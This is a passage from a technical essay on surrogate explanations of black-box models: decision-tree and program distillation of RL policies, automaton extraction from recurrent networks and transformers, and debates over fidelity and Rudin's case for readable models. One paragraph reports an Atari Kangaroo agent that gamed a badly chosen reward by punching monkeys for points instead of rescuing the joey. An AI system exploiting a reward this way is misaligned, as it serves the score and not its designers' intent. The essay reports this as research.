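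The programs were slower than the networks. They lapped the easier track in 62 seconds, compared with 54 for the networks, and the harder one, Aalborg, in 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50. Their steering also varied less, with a standard deviation about a quarter of the networks'. When Verma and colleagues tested both on four unfamiliar tracks, the networks crashed on all of them and the programs finished. A reader who took a program as a description of its network would have wrongly expected the network to finish too.

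Verma and colleagues saw this transfer as an advantage of programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that gave less credit for speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier track, and about 70 to 75% of those also finished each of two new tracks. Four of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, the harder track, and all four finished both of its test tracks. Slower driving therefore seems to explain much of the difference. A drawback is that most of the networks trained this way never learned to complete their own track.

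Some behaviour can't be expressed in the chosen language. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later method from Verma's group, addresses this by training the network to stay close to what a program can represent. This helps someone building a new controller, but an investigator studying a finished black box can't retrain it to suit the surrogate.

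### Linear leaves, soft trees and regions

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, copied the Q-values themselves. They grew one tree per action, with a linear model in each leaf to predict that action's value. The algorithm updates the linear models as play produces new data, and splits a leaf when further updates no longer help much. It chooses the split that leaves the least variation in Q-values on each side.

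A surrogate can predict Q-values accurately and still choose different actions from the network. An error of 0.2 can reverse the choice between two actions whose true values are 10.0 and 10.1, but an error of 2 in each value can't reverse it when the true values are 5 and 10. Liu and colleagues compared their trees with five other kinds on cart-pole, a car that must climb a hill, and the mobile game Flappy Bird. Another type of tree with linear leaves predicted the Q-values better on two of the three tasks, but Liu and colleagues' trees came closest to the network's reward. They attribute this to a balance between matching the network over many states and matching it on the few that matter most for performance.

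Soft decision trees replace each yes-or-no test with a probability. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the features and converts it into a chance of going left or right. *SkillTree* (2024) explains that this lets ordinary deep reinforcement learning adjust the whole tree in small steps, so a soft tree can be the original policy or a surrogate for one. Soft trees are harder to read, however, because the output can mix the answers of every leaf. For cart-pole, which has four features, a soft tree of depth 8 contains 255 nodes with five numbers each, not counting the leaves.

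*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared soft and ordinary trees of depths 2 to 9, fitted to 148,452 decisions made by a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters. Both types could match the network's performance, so soft trees had no clear advantage in reward on this task.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the tree with a set of reference states, each with its own linear function. A new state uses the function of the nearest reference state. The algorithm starts with one function for all states and adds more where the black box's critic, the network that estimates Q-values, gives the surrogate's action a low value. Deproost and colleagues report performance close to the original policy's with a reasonable number of functions. However, the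 algorithm uses the value of the surrogate's action rather than the loss compared with the black box's action, so it may add functions in states where any policy would do badly. VIPER avoids this by using the difference between two values.

### Trees with no black box behind them

Copying a network may be unnecessary if the goal is a readable policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the network well, even if a quite different tree would solve the task. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

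Training a tree directly is hard because changing a test near the root changes which states the policy reaches, and so how useful every later test is. *SPOT* (2025) stresses that a fixed set of states and actions is therefore not enough to optimise a tree policy. Work on both approaches continues. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains trees directly, while *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) still extracts them from networks and then prunes them. A directly trained tree may well control better than an extracted one, but it doesn't describe any existing black box, just as a tree grown on the bank's own repayment records doesn't.

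### Reward and fidelity

Two obvious scores for a policy surrogate are the reward it earns and how often it agrees with the black box. Bastani and colleagues give a theoretical example in which these scores rank two surrogates in opposite order. In a version with ten positions on each side of the start, the black box walks left along a corridor and drops through a hatch at the ninth position, which earns 100. The far right end earns 99. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the black box at 10 of the 11 positions it visits, but earns nothing because it walks past the hatch. One that always goes right agrees at only 1 of its 11 positions, but earns 99.

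The second surrogate works very well as a replacement for the network but doesn't explain it. The reward doesn't show this, because it measures only how well a policy performs, and different policies can often perform equally well. In cart-pole, a policy with a single test earns the maximum reward, so every adequate surrogate gets the same score, however closely it follows the network.

The methods in this section mostly aim to produce surrogates that can replace the black box, which affects their value as explanations. VIPER accepts errors in states where the choice of action matters little in order to be right in critical ones. In the example with 1,000 states, a tree could match the black box in every critical state and still mispredict most of its actions. DAgger uses part of a small tree for states that only the surrogate reaches. Both choices are sensible if the tree will act in place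 of the black box. If a person will only read the tree, compounding error matters much less, and the most relevant measure is fidelity on the states the black box visits. An investigator could report this fidelity, the fidelity on the states the surrogate visits, and the surrogate's reward.

Even perfect fidelity can be uninformative. *ReShap* (2026) extracted trees from agents trained on several games, and the tree for one Ms. Pac-Man agent was a single leaf because the agent had taken the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A RoadRunner agent also repeated a single action in all 278,159 of its recorded states. The trees correctly show this repetition, but not whether the agents would act differently in other states.

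### The opponent's paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, makes the best case for using readable policies to find mistakes. They trained small networks to play Atari games from a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the paddle to the ball, then used VIPER to turn each network into a decision tree. With some human guidance, the trees scored about as well as ordinary image-based networks, or better, on all nine games.

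In one Pong state, the tree reached its decision by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles, largely ignoring the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for their own agents and for image-based networks. The image-based networks had looked sensible because importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles. Hiding an object could also confuse a network because the picture is unfamiliar. A second test partly addresses this by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it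 after each return. When Delfosse and colleagues trained new agents without the opponent in the list of objects, those agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

They call this reliance previously unknown, which slightly overstates its novelty. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had used importance maps to argue that a Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had found that agents learned better against an opponent that always tracked the ball, and had suggested that agents use the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball is. The tree added a specific rule that a person could read and test.

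VIPER's Pong tree, from 2018, could not have exposed this problem because its inputs described the ball and the player's paddle but not the opponent's. The network it copied took the whole screen as input. If that network relied on the opponent's paddle, as the image-based networks in the later study did, the tree achieved the same perfect score using different cues. A surrogate can reveal a cue only if the investigator includes it among the surrogate's features.

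Delfosse and colleagues found a different kind of problem in the game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Their agent's decisions showed that it was punching monkeys on the bottom floor, which earns more points than the rescue. The agent was correctly pursuing a badly chosen reward. When it was also rewarded for getting closer to the joey, it completed the level.

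## Extracting finite automata from sequence models

A decision tree can copy a policy whose action depends only on the current observation. Many policies also use memory, and so do recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each symbol. The natural surrogate for such a system is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol.

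The goal of extraction is to find a finite automaton that accepts the same strings as a given network, preferably one with few enough states to draw on a page. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string of a's and b's has an even number of a's. It starts in the accepting state, switches states on each a, and stays in the same state on each b.

Two strings can lead to the same state only if every continuation gets the same answer after both. In the even-a's example, "b" and "aa" can share a state, but "b" and "a" can't. The smallest automaton for a language has exactly one state for each group of strings that no continuation separates. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, recapped in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025). If there are infinitely many groups, no finite automaton can represent the language exactly.

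### Angluin's L*

Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) showed how to find this smallest automaton with two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the black box accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the black box and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

Her algorithm, L*, keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string and each column for a continuation, and a cell is 1 if the black box accepts the string followed by the continuation. The upper rows are candidate states. The lower rows extend the upper ones by one symbol to show where each transition leads.

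Suppose someone trained a network to accept strings with an even number of a's. L* starts with the empty string as its only upper row and only column, and queries the empty string, "a" and "b". The answers are 1, 0 and 1. A table is closed when every lower row matches some upper row. This one isn't, because the row for "a" is 0 and the only upper row is 1. L* therefore moves "a" to the upper part and queries "aa" and "ab", which return 1 and 0. Every lower row now has a match, so after five queries the table gives the two-state automaton described above, which matches the network if the network has learned the intended rule.

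But suppose the network has learned to reject strings with exactly one a and accept all others. The five answers are the same as before, so L* conjectures the same automaton. The string "aaa" is a counterexample, because the automaton rejects it and the network accepts it. L* adds "aaa" and its prefixes to the upper rows and queries their extensions.

The table now fails the other condition, consistency. Upper strings with identical rows should still have identical rows after any one symbol is added to both. The empty string and "aa" both have the row 1, but adding an a to each gives "a", which the network rejects, and "aaa", which it accepts. They can't be the same state, so L* adds "a" as a second column to separate them:

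| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by "a" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| aa | 1 | 1 |
| aaa | 1 | 1 |
| *Lower rows:* b | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 1 |
| aab | 1 | 1 |
| aaaa | 1 | 1 |
| aaab | 1 | 1 |

The table is closed and consistent, and the three different rows in its upper part become the automaton's states: no a so far, one a, and two or more. This automaton matches the network exactly, including its mistake, and L* needed the network's answers on only 14 strings. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* makes at most $n$ conjectures for a language whose smallest automaton has $n$ states.

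### Replacing the equivalence query with random tests

A network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries, because there are infinitely many strings and any finite set of answers fits infinitely many languages. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) suggests that it could be unreasonable to expect even a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and proposes random tests as a practical substitute.

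The investigator draws strings from some distribution and compares the automaton with the black box on each. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the investigator accepts the automaton. For the $i$-th conjecture, the number of tests is

$$n_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\Big),$$

rounded up. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this is 530 tests for the first conjecture, 600 for the second and 1,154 for the tenth.

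The formula comes from bounding the chance that the tests miss an error. If the $i$-th conjecture is wrong on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, the chance that all $n_i$ tests miss the error is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon n_i} = \delta/2^i$. Over all conjectures, these chances add up to at most $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \dots = \delta$, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the investigator doesn't accept an automaton that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ or more of the distribution.

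The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the tests were drawn. For example, a black box might accept a string when its parentheses balance, and the tests might be strings of ten characters drawn uniformly from 26 letters and two parentheses. An automaton that is right up to two levels of nesting, but rejects anything deeper, is wrong on only about one such string in 3 million, so it would almost certainly pass 530 tests. Yet it would be wrong about every correctly nested string with three levels, and those could be most of the inputs in some applications.

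### Searching the hidden states for counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for counterexamples inside the network. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They start with a single region. The program then walks through this automaton and L*'s conjecture in parallel until the two conflict, and submits the strings involved to the network.

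If L*'s conjecture is wrong on one of these strings, that string is the counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, so the program splits one and restarts the walk. The network's output settles every conflict, so each counterexample is genuine, as is every state that L* adds in response. Even when the two automata agree, both may differ from the network. Unlike random testing, which bounds the error on a stated distribution, this search gives no error bound.

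Weiss and colleagues' method works well on networks that have learned a simple rule. It recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds. The researchers also trained 54 networks on random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states, and recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of them within 30 seconds. An older method, which divides each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals in advance, often produced more than 60,000 states and hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

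They compared their search with random testing on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses among letters. No finite automaton can do this at every nesting depth, and each new counterexample typically let L* add one more level to its automaton. In 400 seconds the search reached eight levels for both networks, while random testing reached two for one network and three for the other. On the networks' training strings, which contained a lot of deep nesting, the automata from the search had a fidelity of 99.98%, compared with 87.12% and 94.19% for those from random testing.

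### Networks with perfect test scores

The search also found mistakes in networks that seemed to have none. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search took 1.6 seconds to find that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one it was given at the start.

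Another network, trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them, also had perfect training and test scores. L* conjectured the intended seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. The search took another 85 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". A third network, trained on simple bracketed lists, accepted "[S,", which is never closed.

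Weiss and colleagues take this as a reason to interpret test scores with extreme caution, and the examples support their view. An investigator can use these strings without trusting the extracted automaton, because anyone can submit "25.net" to the network and check how it is classified.

The automata were less useful here. By the time limit, L* had built 118 states for the digits network and 441 for the lists network. Both automata matched their networks on all the training strings, but a diagram with 441 states doesn't explain much. For the email network, the last automaton had 134 states and was right about the training strings only slightly more often than chance.

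Exact learning works poorly when a network makes isolated mistakes. Suppose a network correctly decides whether a string has an even number of a's, except for one string of 20 symbols. An exact automaton needs a separate state for each of that string's 21 beginnings (counting the empty one and the whole string) as well as the original two, so one exception increases the number of states from 2 to 23. Random tests would probably miss the exception and leave the investigator with the two-state automaton, which summarises the network better but omits its mistake.

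### State machines from recurrent policies

A policy's surrogate has to return actions, so it is usually a Moore machine, an automaton with an output attached to each state. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted such machines from policies for six Atari games. Their method uses the network's internals, so it isn't strictly model induction.

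One method for extracting a finite automaton from a policy network with memory first trains two small networks, one for the policy's memory and one for its image features, to compress their inputs into codes whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1 and to reconstruct the inputs from the codes. It then inserts both networks into the policy, so that the memory and image features pass through these codes. If the score drops, it trains the combined network further to match the original policy's action probabilities. Finally, it runs the combined network, lists the codes that occur, tabulates the transitions, and merges interchangeable states and observations.

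A memory code with 64 entries has $3^{64}$ possible values, but very few of them occurred. For each game, this table gives the smallest machine among those with the best score:

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
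| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The machines show how each policy uses memory. In Pong, the action depends only on the current observation, so the policy needs no memory. The Bowling policy doesn't use the screen at all. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats the same sequence of actions, which isn't obvious from watching it play. This strategy presumably works because Koul and colleagues used versions of the games without randomness. The Freeway policy always moves up.

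The machine lost points in Breakout because it never pressed the button required to continue after clearing the first board, so it ran out of time. This situation makes up a tiny share of the recorded play, so the compression networks reconstruct it poorly.

Small machines can still be hard to interpret. Each of Pong's ten observation symbols stands for a set of images, and Koul and colleagues hadn't worked out what the symbols meant in any game. Merging states can make interpretation harder, because, as Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, it can combine states with different meanings. For instance, a policy might wait in the same way for a ball to arrive and for a new round to begin, and the minimal machine would have one state for both. Danesh and colleagues instead start from the unmerged machine and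 apply only reductions that preserve the policy's key decision points.

### Weighted automata

Many sequence models return a number, such as the probability of a sentence or a score for how positive a review is. A weighted automaton has a starting vector $\alpha$, a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$ and a final vector $\beta$, and it gives the string $w_1 \dots w_n$ the value

$$g(w) = \alpha^\top A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_n}\,\beta.$$

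A weighted automaton with two states can count the a's in a string of any length, which an ordinary finite automaton can't do. Let the initial vector be $\alpha = (1, 0)$ and the final vector be $\beta = (0, 1)$. Let $A_b$ leave a vector unchanged, and let $A_a$ add the first entry to the second. Reading "aba" changes the vector from (1, 0) to (1, 1), then leaves it unchanged, then changes it to (1, 2). $\beta$ selects the second entry, so the value is 2.

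*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) uses a weighted version of L*. The automata it extracted from a network that scored balanced parentheses approximated the network well up to a certain nesting depth, although a weighted automaton cannot perform this task exactly.

Automata are harder to extract for natural language because its vocabulary is large. L* needs a row for every state followed by every symbol, so with 20 states and 10,000 words it makes 200,000 queries to fill a single column. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, note that exact learning scales poorly, partly for this reason, and build transitions from recorded runs of the network instead. Most words never occur in most states during these runs, which leaves gaps in the transition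 matrices. Filling those gaps made their automata more precise than those of earlier methods on two language data sets. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) also uses the matrices to describe words, so a reader can compare how two words affect the network.

L* requires a finite set of symbols, so it can't be used when the inputs are lists of decimal numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles such inputs by learning a different kind of automaton, a lattice automaton, and it also learns only from recorded runs.

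### Transformers and language models

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses all the symbols read so far instead of updating a single hidden state with each symbol. Weiss and colleagues' search therefore doesn't carry over directly. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with a machine that has a continuous state, then applies L* to that machine.

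*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the intermediate machine is a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer, so the extracted automaton describes the recurrent network instead of the transformer. The automaton's errors can add to the network's. The paper also argues that the intermediate step is unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a language of this kind must already be simulating the states.

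In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) used random tests, which need no hidden state, to extract grammars from a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. They used the sample sizes given above. A grammar can describe nesting of any depth in a few rules. Their version of L* works on trees, in which each opening bracket branches to the bracket that closes it.

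The method da Silva and Yovine started from fills in "reject" for every badly matched string without querying the network. On the transformer, it stopped after 136 membership queries with a two-state automaton and two rules, which were exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. When da Silva and Yovine also submitted the 78 badly matched strings that had come up during extraction, the transformer accepted 33 of them, so the extracted grammar was not proof that the transformer had learned its task.

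When they let L* use those answers, the automaton grew to 53 states and the grammar to 259 rules, most of them redundant. The transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 badly matched queries (79%). This isn't an estimate of its error rate, because the queries weren't a random sample and different trees can produce the same string. Still, the transformer clearly hadn't learned to recognise balanced brackets, and the two-rule grammar was right only because the method had assumed the answers on all the strings where the transformer went wrong. As a check, they ran the same procedure on 15 systems that did follow grammars of this type, and none accepted any of 24,228 badly matched queries.

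That transformer had an alphabet of two symbols. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, filling one column of a table with 53 states would take 5.3 million queries, and a model of ordinary text would surely need far more states. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal reduction from the decoder-only transformers used in language models to weighted automata. It also reports a computational barrier for realistic vocabularies, and gives this as the reason nobody has managed to verify practical language models this way. It suggests testing statistically whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a reference model. This may be useful for checking a model, but it doesn't produce a readable automaton.

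## Whether matching outputs amounts to an explanation

When Bastani and colleagues introduced their tree-extraction method in 2017, they claimed more for it than a good match. If a tree approximates the black box well, they wrote, it "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model", so a data scientist can find problems in the model by inspecting the tree. If that were true, high fidelity would guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. The argument against it is short:

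1. Fidelity measures how often two models give the same output on a stated set of inputs.
2. Two models can give the same output on nearly all of those inputs, or on all of them, while using different features.
3. Models that use different features perform different computations.
4. A surrogate with high fidelity may therefore perform a different computation from the black box.

The 2017 claim is true if "computation" means only the function from inputs to outputs, but then it means only that the outputs match. A data scientist needs more than that to find out whether a model relies on the wrong feature.

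A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who missed a payment in the past year and approves everyone else. The bank also records late fees. The two records agree for 98% of applicants, and for the rest a lender waived the fee or charged one by mistake. A surrogate that tests only for a late fee has a fidelity of 98%, even though the model doesn't use late fees. An applicant who trusted this surrogate might get her late fee struck from the record, apply again, and be refused again because of the missed payment.

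A tree learner with both features and plenty of data would pick missed payments, which match the model's decisions perfectly. It can choose the wrong feature if it lacks data on missed payments or has too few examples to tell the two features apart. With 50 applicants at a node, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the two features agree for all of them.

Perfect fidelity doesn't rule the problem out either, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove with two features that are always equal. The black box tests whether one of them is at least 0, and the surrogate tests whether the other is. They agree on every input that ever occurs. (Osbert Bastani was an author of both this proof and the 2017 claim.)

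Lakkaraju and Bastani also bound how much fidelity a surrogate must lose by leaving out a feature that the black box uses. Let $e$ be the disagreement of the best surrogate that may use the feature. Let $r$ be the disagreement between the black box and the best model of any complexity that does without it. Let $a$ be the extra error from keeping the feature out of a readable copy of that second model. Some readable surrogate without the feature then has a fidelity of at least

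$$1 - e - 2r - a.$$

With $e$ = 2%, $r$ = 1% and $a$ = 0, the bound is 96%. The bound is high whenever the other features contain nearly the same information as the missing one, which is common in data about people.

The same is true of trained models. Mairhöfer and colleagues found surrogates that matched a random forest's predictions well but used noticeably different variables. Bastani and colleagues' own stability test also counts against the 2017 claim, because trees whose splits change from run to run can't all mirror the same computation.

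### Whether unrealistic queries should count

An investigator who can query the black box can separate features that usually occur together. When she submits an applicant with a missed payment but no late fee, the model refuses and the surrogate approves. She can then change one record at a time to see which one affects the model's decision. These queries are reasonable because such applicants exist. The method is harder to justify when two features rarely or never differ, because the queries then have to describe people who don't exist.

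The case against counting such queries is a familiar one: training never constrained the model's answers to them, and those answers affect nobody.

The first of two replies is that correlated features may not stay correlated. If lenders stopped charging late fees, the late-fee surrogate would approve everybody. If one applicant in ten had missed a payment, its fidelity would fall to 90%, and it would wrongly predict approval for every applicant the model refused.

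The other reply is that impossible inputs do reach models, through clerical errors. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this point about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

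Unrealistic inputs matter to someone who wants to know what the model's decisions depend on, but not to someone who only wants to predict its decisions about this year's applicants. The late-fee surrogate will serve the second purpose quite well. When two features are tied by definition, such as age and date of birth, it seems reasonable to report them as one feature and leave open which of the two the model uses.

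### Same outputs, different steps

Sometimes no query can show which procedure a black box uses, because different procedures can return the same output for every input. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, both put a list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and places each among those it has already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort passes through 2, 4, 3, 1 and then 2, 3, 4, 1 before it reaches 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort turns the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, then merges them into the same final list.

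Insertion sort and merge sort return identical lists for every possible input. Each is therefore a surrogate for the other with perfect fidelity, but a wrong description of the other's steps. Comparing their outputs would never distinguish them, but timing them would, because on 1,000 items in reverse order insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes about 5,000.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts. A limited set of queries underdetermines the function, and adding queries helps narrow it down. A complete set determines the function but not the mechanism that computes it. For example, the small network, the formula and a person counting the 1s all give the same answer for parity but reach it by different steps.

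Often the difference in procedure doesn't matter, since an applicant gets the same decision either way. It matters more to someone who wants to modify the system or know whether it estimates an applicant's ethnicity while reaching a decision. They have to examine the system's internal workings, which researchers can now partly do even with deep networks.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and build models that are readable from the start.

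She argues in part that explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matched the original completely, she writes, it would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. This is not literally true, because the exact trees of Vidal and colleagues match a forest on every input without being that forest. But she is still right that nobody would need the black box, because anyone with a perfect copy that people can read may as well use that instead.

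She adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users who can't tell which tenth can't trust any of them. This seems too strong when users can query the black box, because they can check whether the surrogate agrees with it on their own case. But a query doesn't show whether the two agree for the same reason.

Rudin's main example is a dispute about COMPAS and race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to recorded COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Black defendants had higher scores even after the regression allowed for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin treats the regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and objects that ProPublica had no grounds for assuming that the two use the same features.

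A small example shows how a surrogate can find an effect of race that isn't there. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20, 3 at 35 and 2 at 50. Half of group X are 20 and half are 50, while everyone in group Y is 35. An analyst fits this surrogate:

$$g = 12 - 0.2 \times \text{age} - 2 \times [\text{group Y}].$$

The surrogate reproduces every observed score exactly, but it gives members of group X two extra points that the black box doesn't. The two points come from fitting a straight line to a curve. Querying both models about a 35-year-old from group X would expose the error, because the surrogate returns 5 and the black box returns 3. ProPublica worked from recorded scores and couldn't submit such a query.

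Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that something like this happened. They looked at the lowest raw score at each age, assuming it belonged to someone whose record added nothing to the score. If COMPAS treated age as its documentation describes, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead they fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. When they subtracted this curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

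Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction is also a surrogate, with the same weakness. They had none of the 22 questionnaire answers about education, work and drug use, and they concede that outsiders can't verify their hypotheses. They showed that ProPublica's inference was unreliable, but not that COMPAS ignores race. ProPublica's separate finding, that false alarms were more common among Black defendants, doesn't rely on the regression. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model based only on age would be just as unfair by ProPublica's measure.

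Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules from CORELS, the rule-list solver described earlier. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On the Broward County data, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. She suggests legally forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

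COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against surrogates. Rudin herself notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be a readable model if its owner published it. The case therefore doesn't show that a surrogate must fail when the model is complicated but open to any query. Calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, as she proposes, would prevent a lot of confusion with little effort.

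### What a readable model can't do

For structured data, Rudin has decent evidence against the obvious objection that readable models may be less accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the results and then correct the data improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

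The gap isn't always so small. Eshbaugh's network predicted insurance costs clearly better than a linear model, though a richer readable model might have closed some of that gap. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images, but thinks designers can still make such networks partly readable. She also allows that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but says she hasn't met one. Researchers can test whether a task needs one by fitting a readable model and comparing the two, as her weaker proposal would require.

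Rudin's advice is also addressed to people who choose the model, and refused applicants, journalists and outside auditors don't. ProPublica, for example, couldn't have replaced COMPAS with a rule list. For people in this position, a surrogate and some well-chosen queries may be the best evidence available. Hall takes a middle position, recommending readable models for critical decisions, with post hoc explanations as a further check.

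Several philosophers object to Rudin's premise that a false explanation is a bad one. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other, which is false of every real gas, but it still helps physicists understand gases. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that surrogates are idealised models of this kind. Surrogates work differently from the black box, but every scientific model works differently from its target, so he concludes that this difference doesn't make surrogates mere rationalisations.

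Andrés Páez reaches a similar view in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He holds that the goal is understanding, which depends on who wants to understand and for what purpose. In his view, an explanation can provide understanding without every part of it being true, and approximate models are the best way to understand a system as a whole.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that how well we can understand the world through a model depends less on the model's opacity than on the evidence connecting it to what it represents. If we apply her standard to surrogates, we need evidence connecting the surrogate to the black box, and agreement in outputs is only part of that evidence.

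This defence works when the user knows what the idealisation distorts. Physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure, and they know why. Users of a surrogate with 98% fidelity are given no such information. The late-fee tree's simplification is harmless when forecasting how many applicants the bank will refuse, but damaging to an applicant deciding what to fix. Sullivan seems to agree that an explanation must meet some standard to count as an idealisation. In *SIDEs* (2024) she proposes a test for telling successful idealisations from deceptive explanations, and finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fail it. Local methods often disagree with one another, which is a reason to take that result seriously.

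### An experiment on trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether the choice among faithful surrogates affects people's judgement of a model. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features each. First they asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

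The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. This model was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to people directly and learn what they thought of it. They also fitted three surrogates to it, all with nearly the same fidelity.

In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one surrogate, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it, based on what they had seen.

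| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

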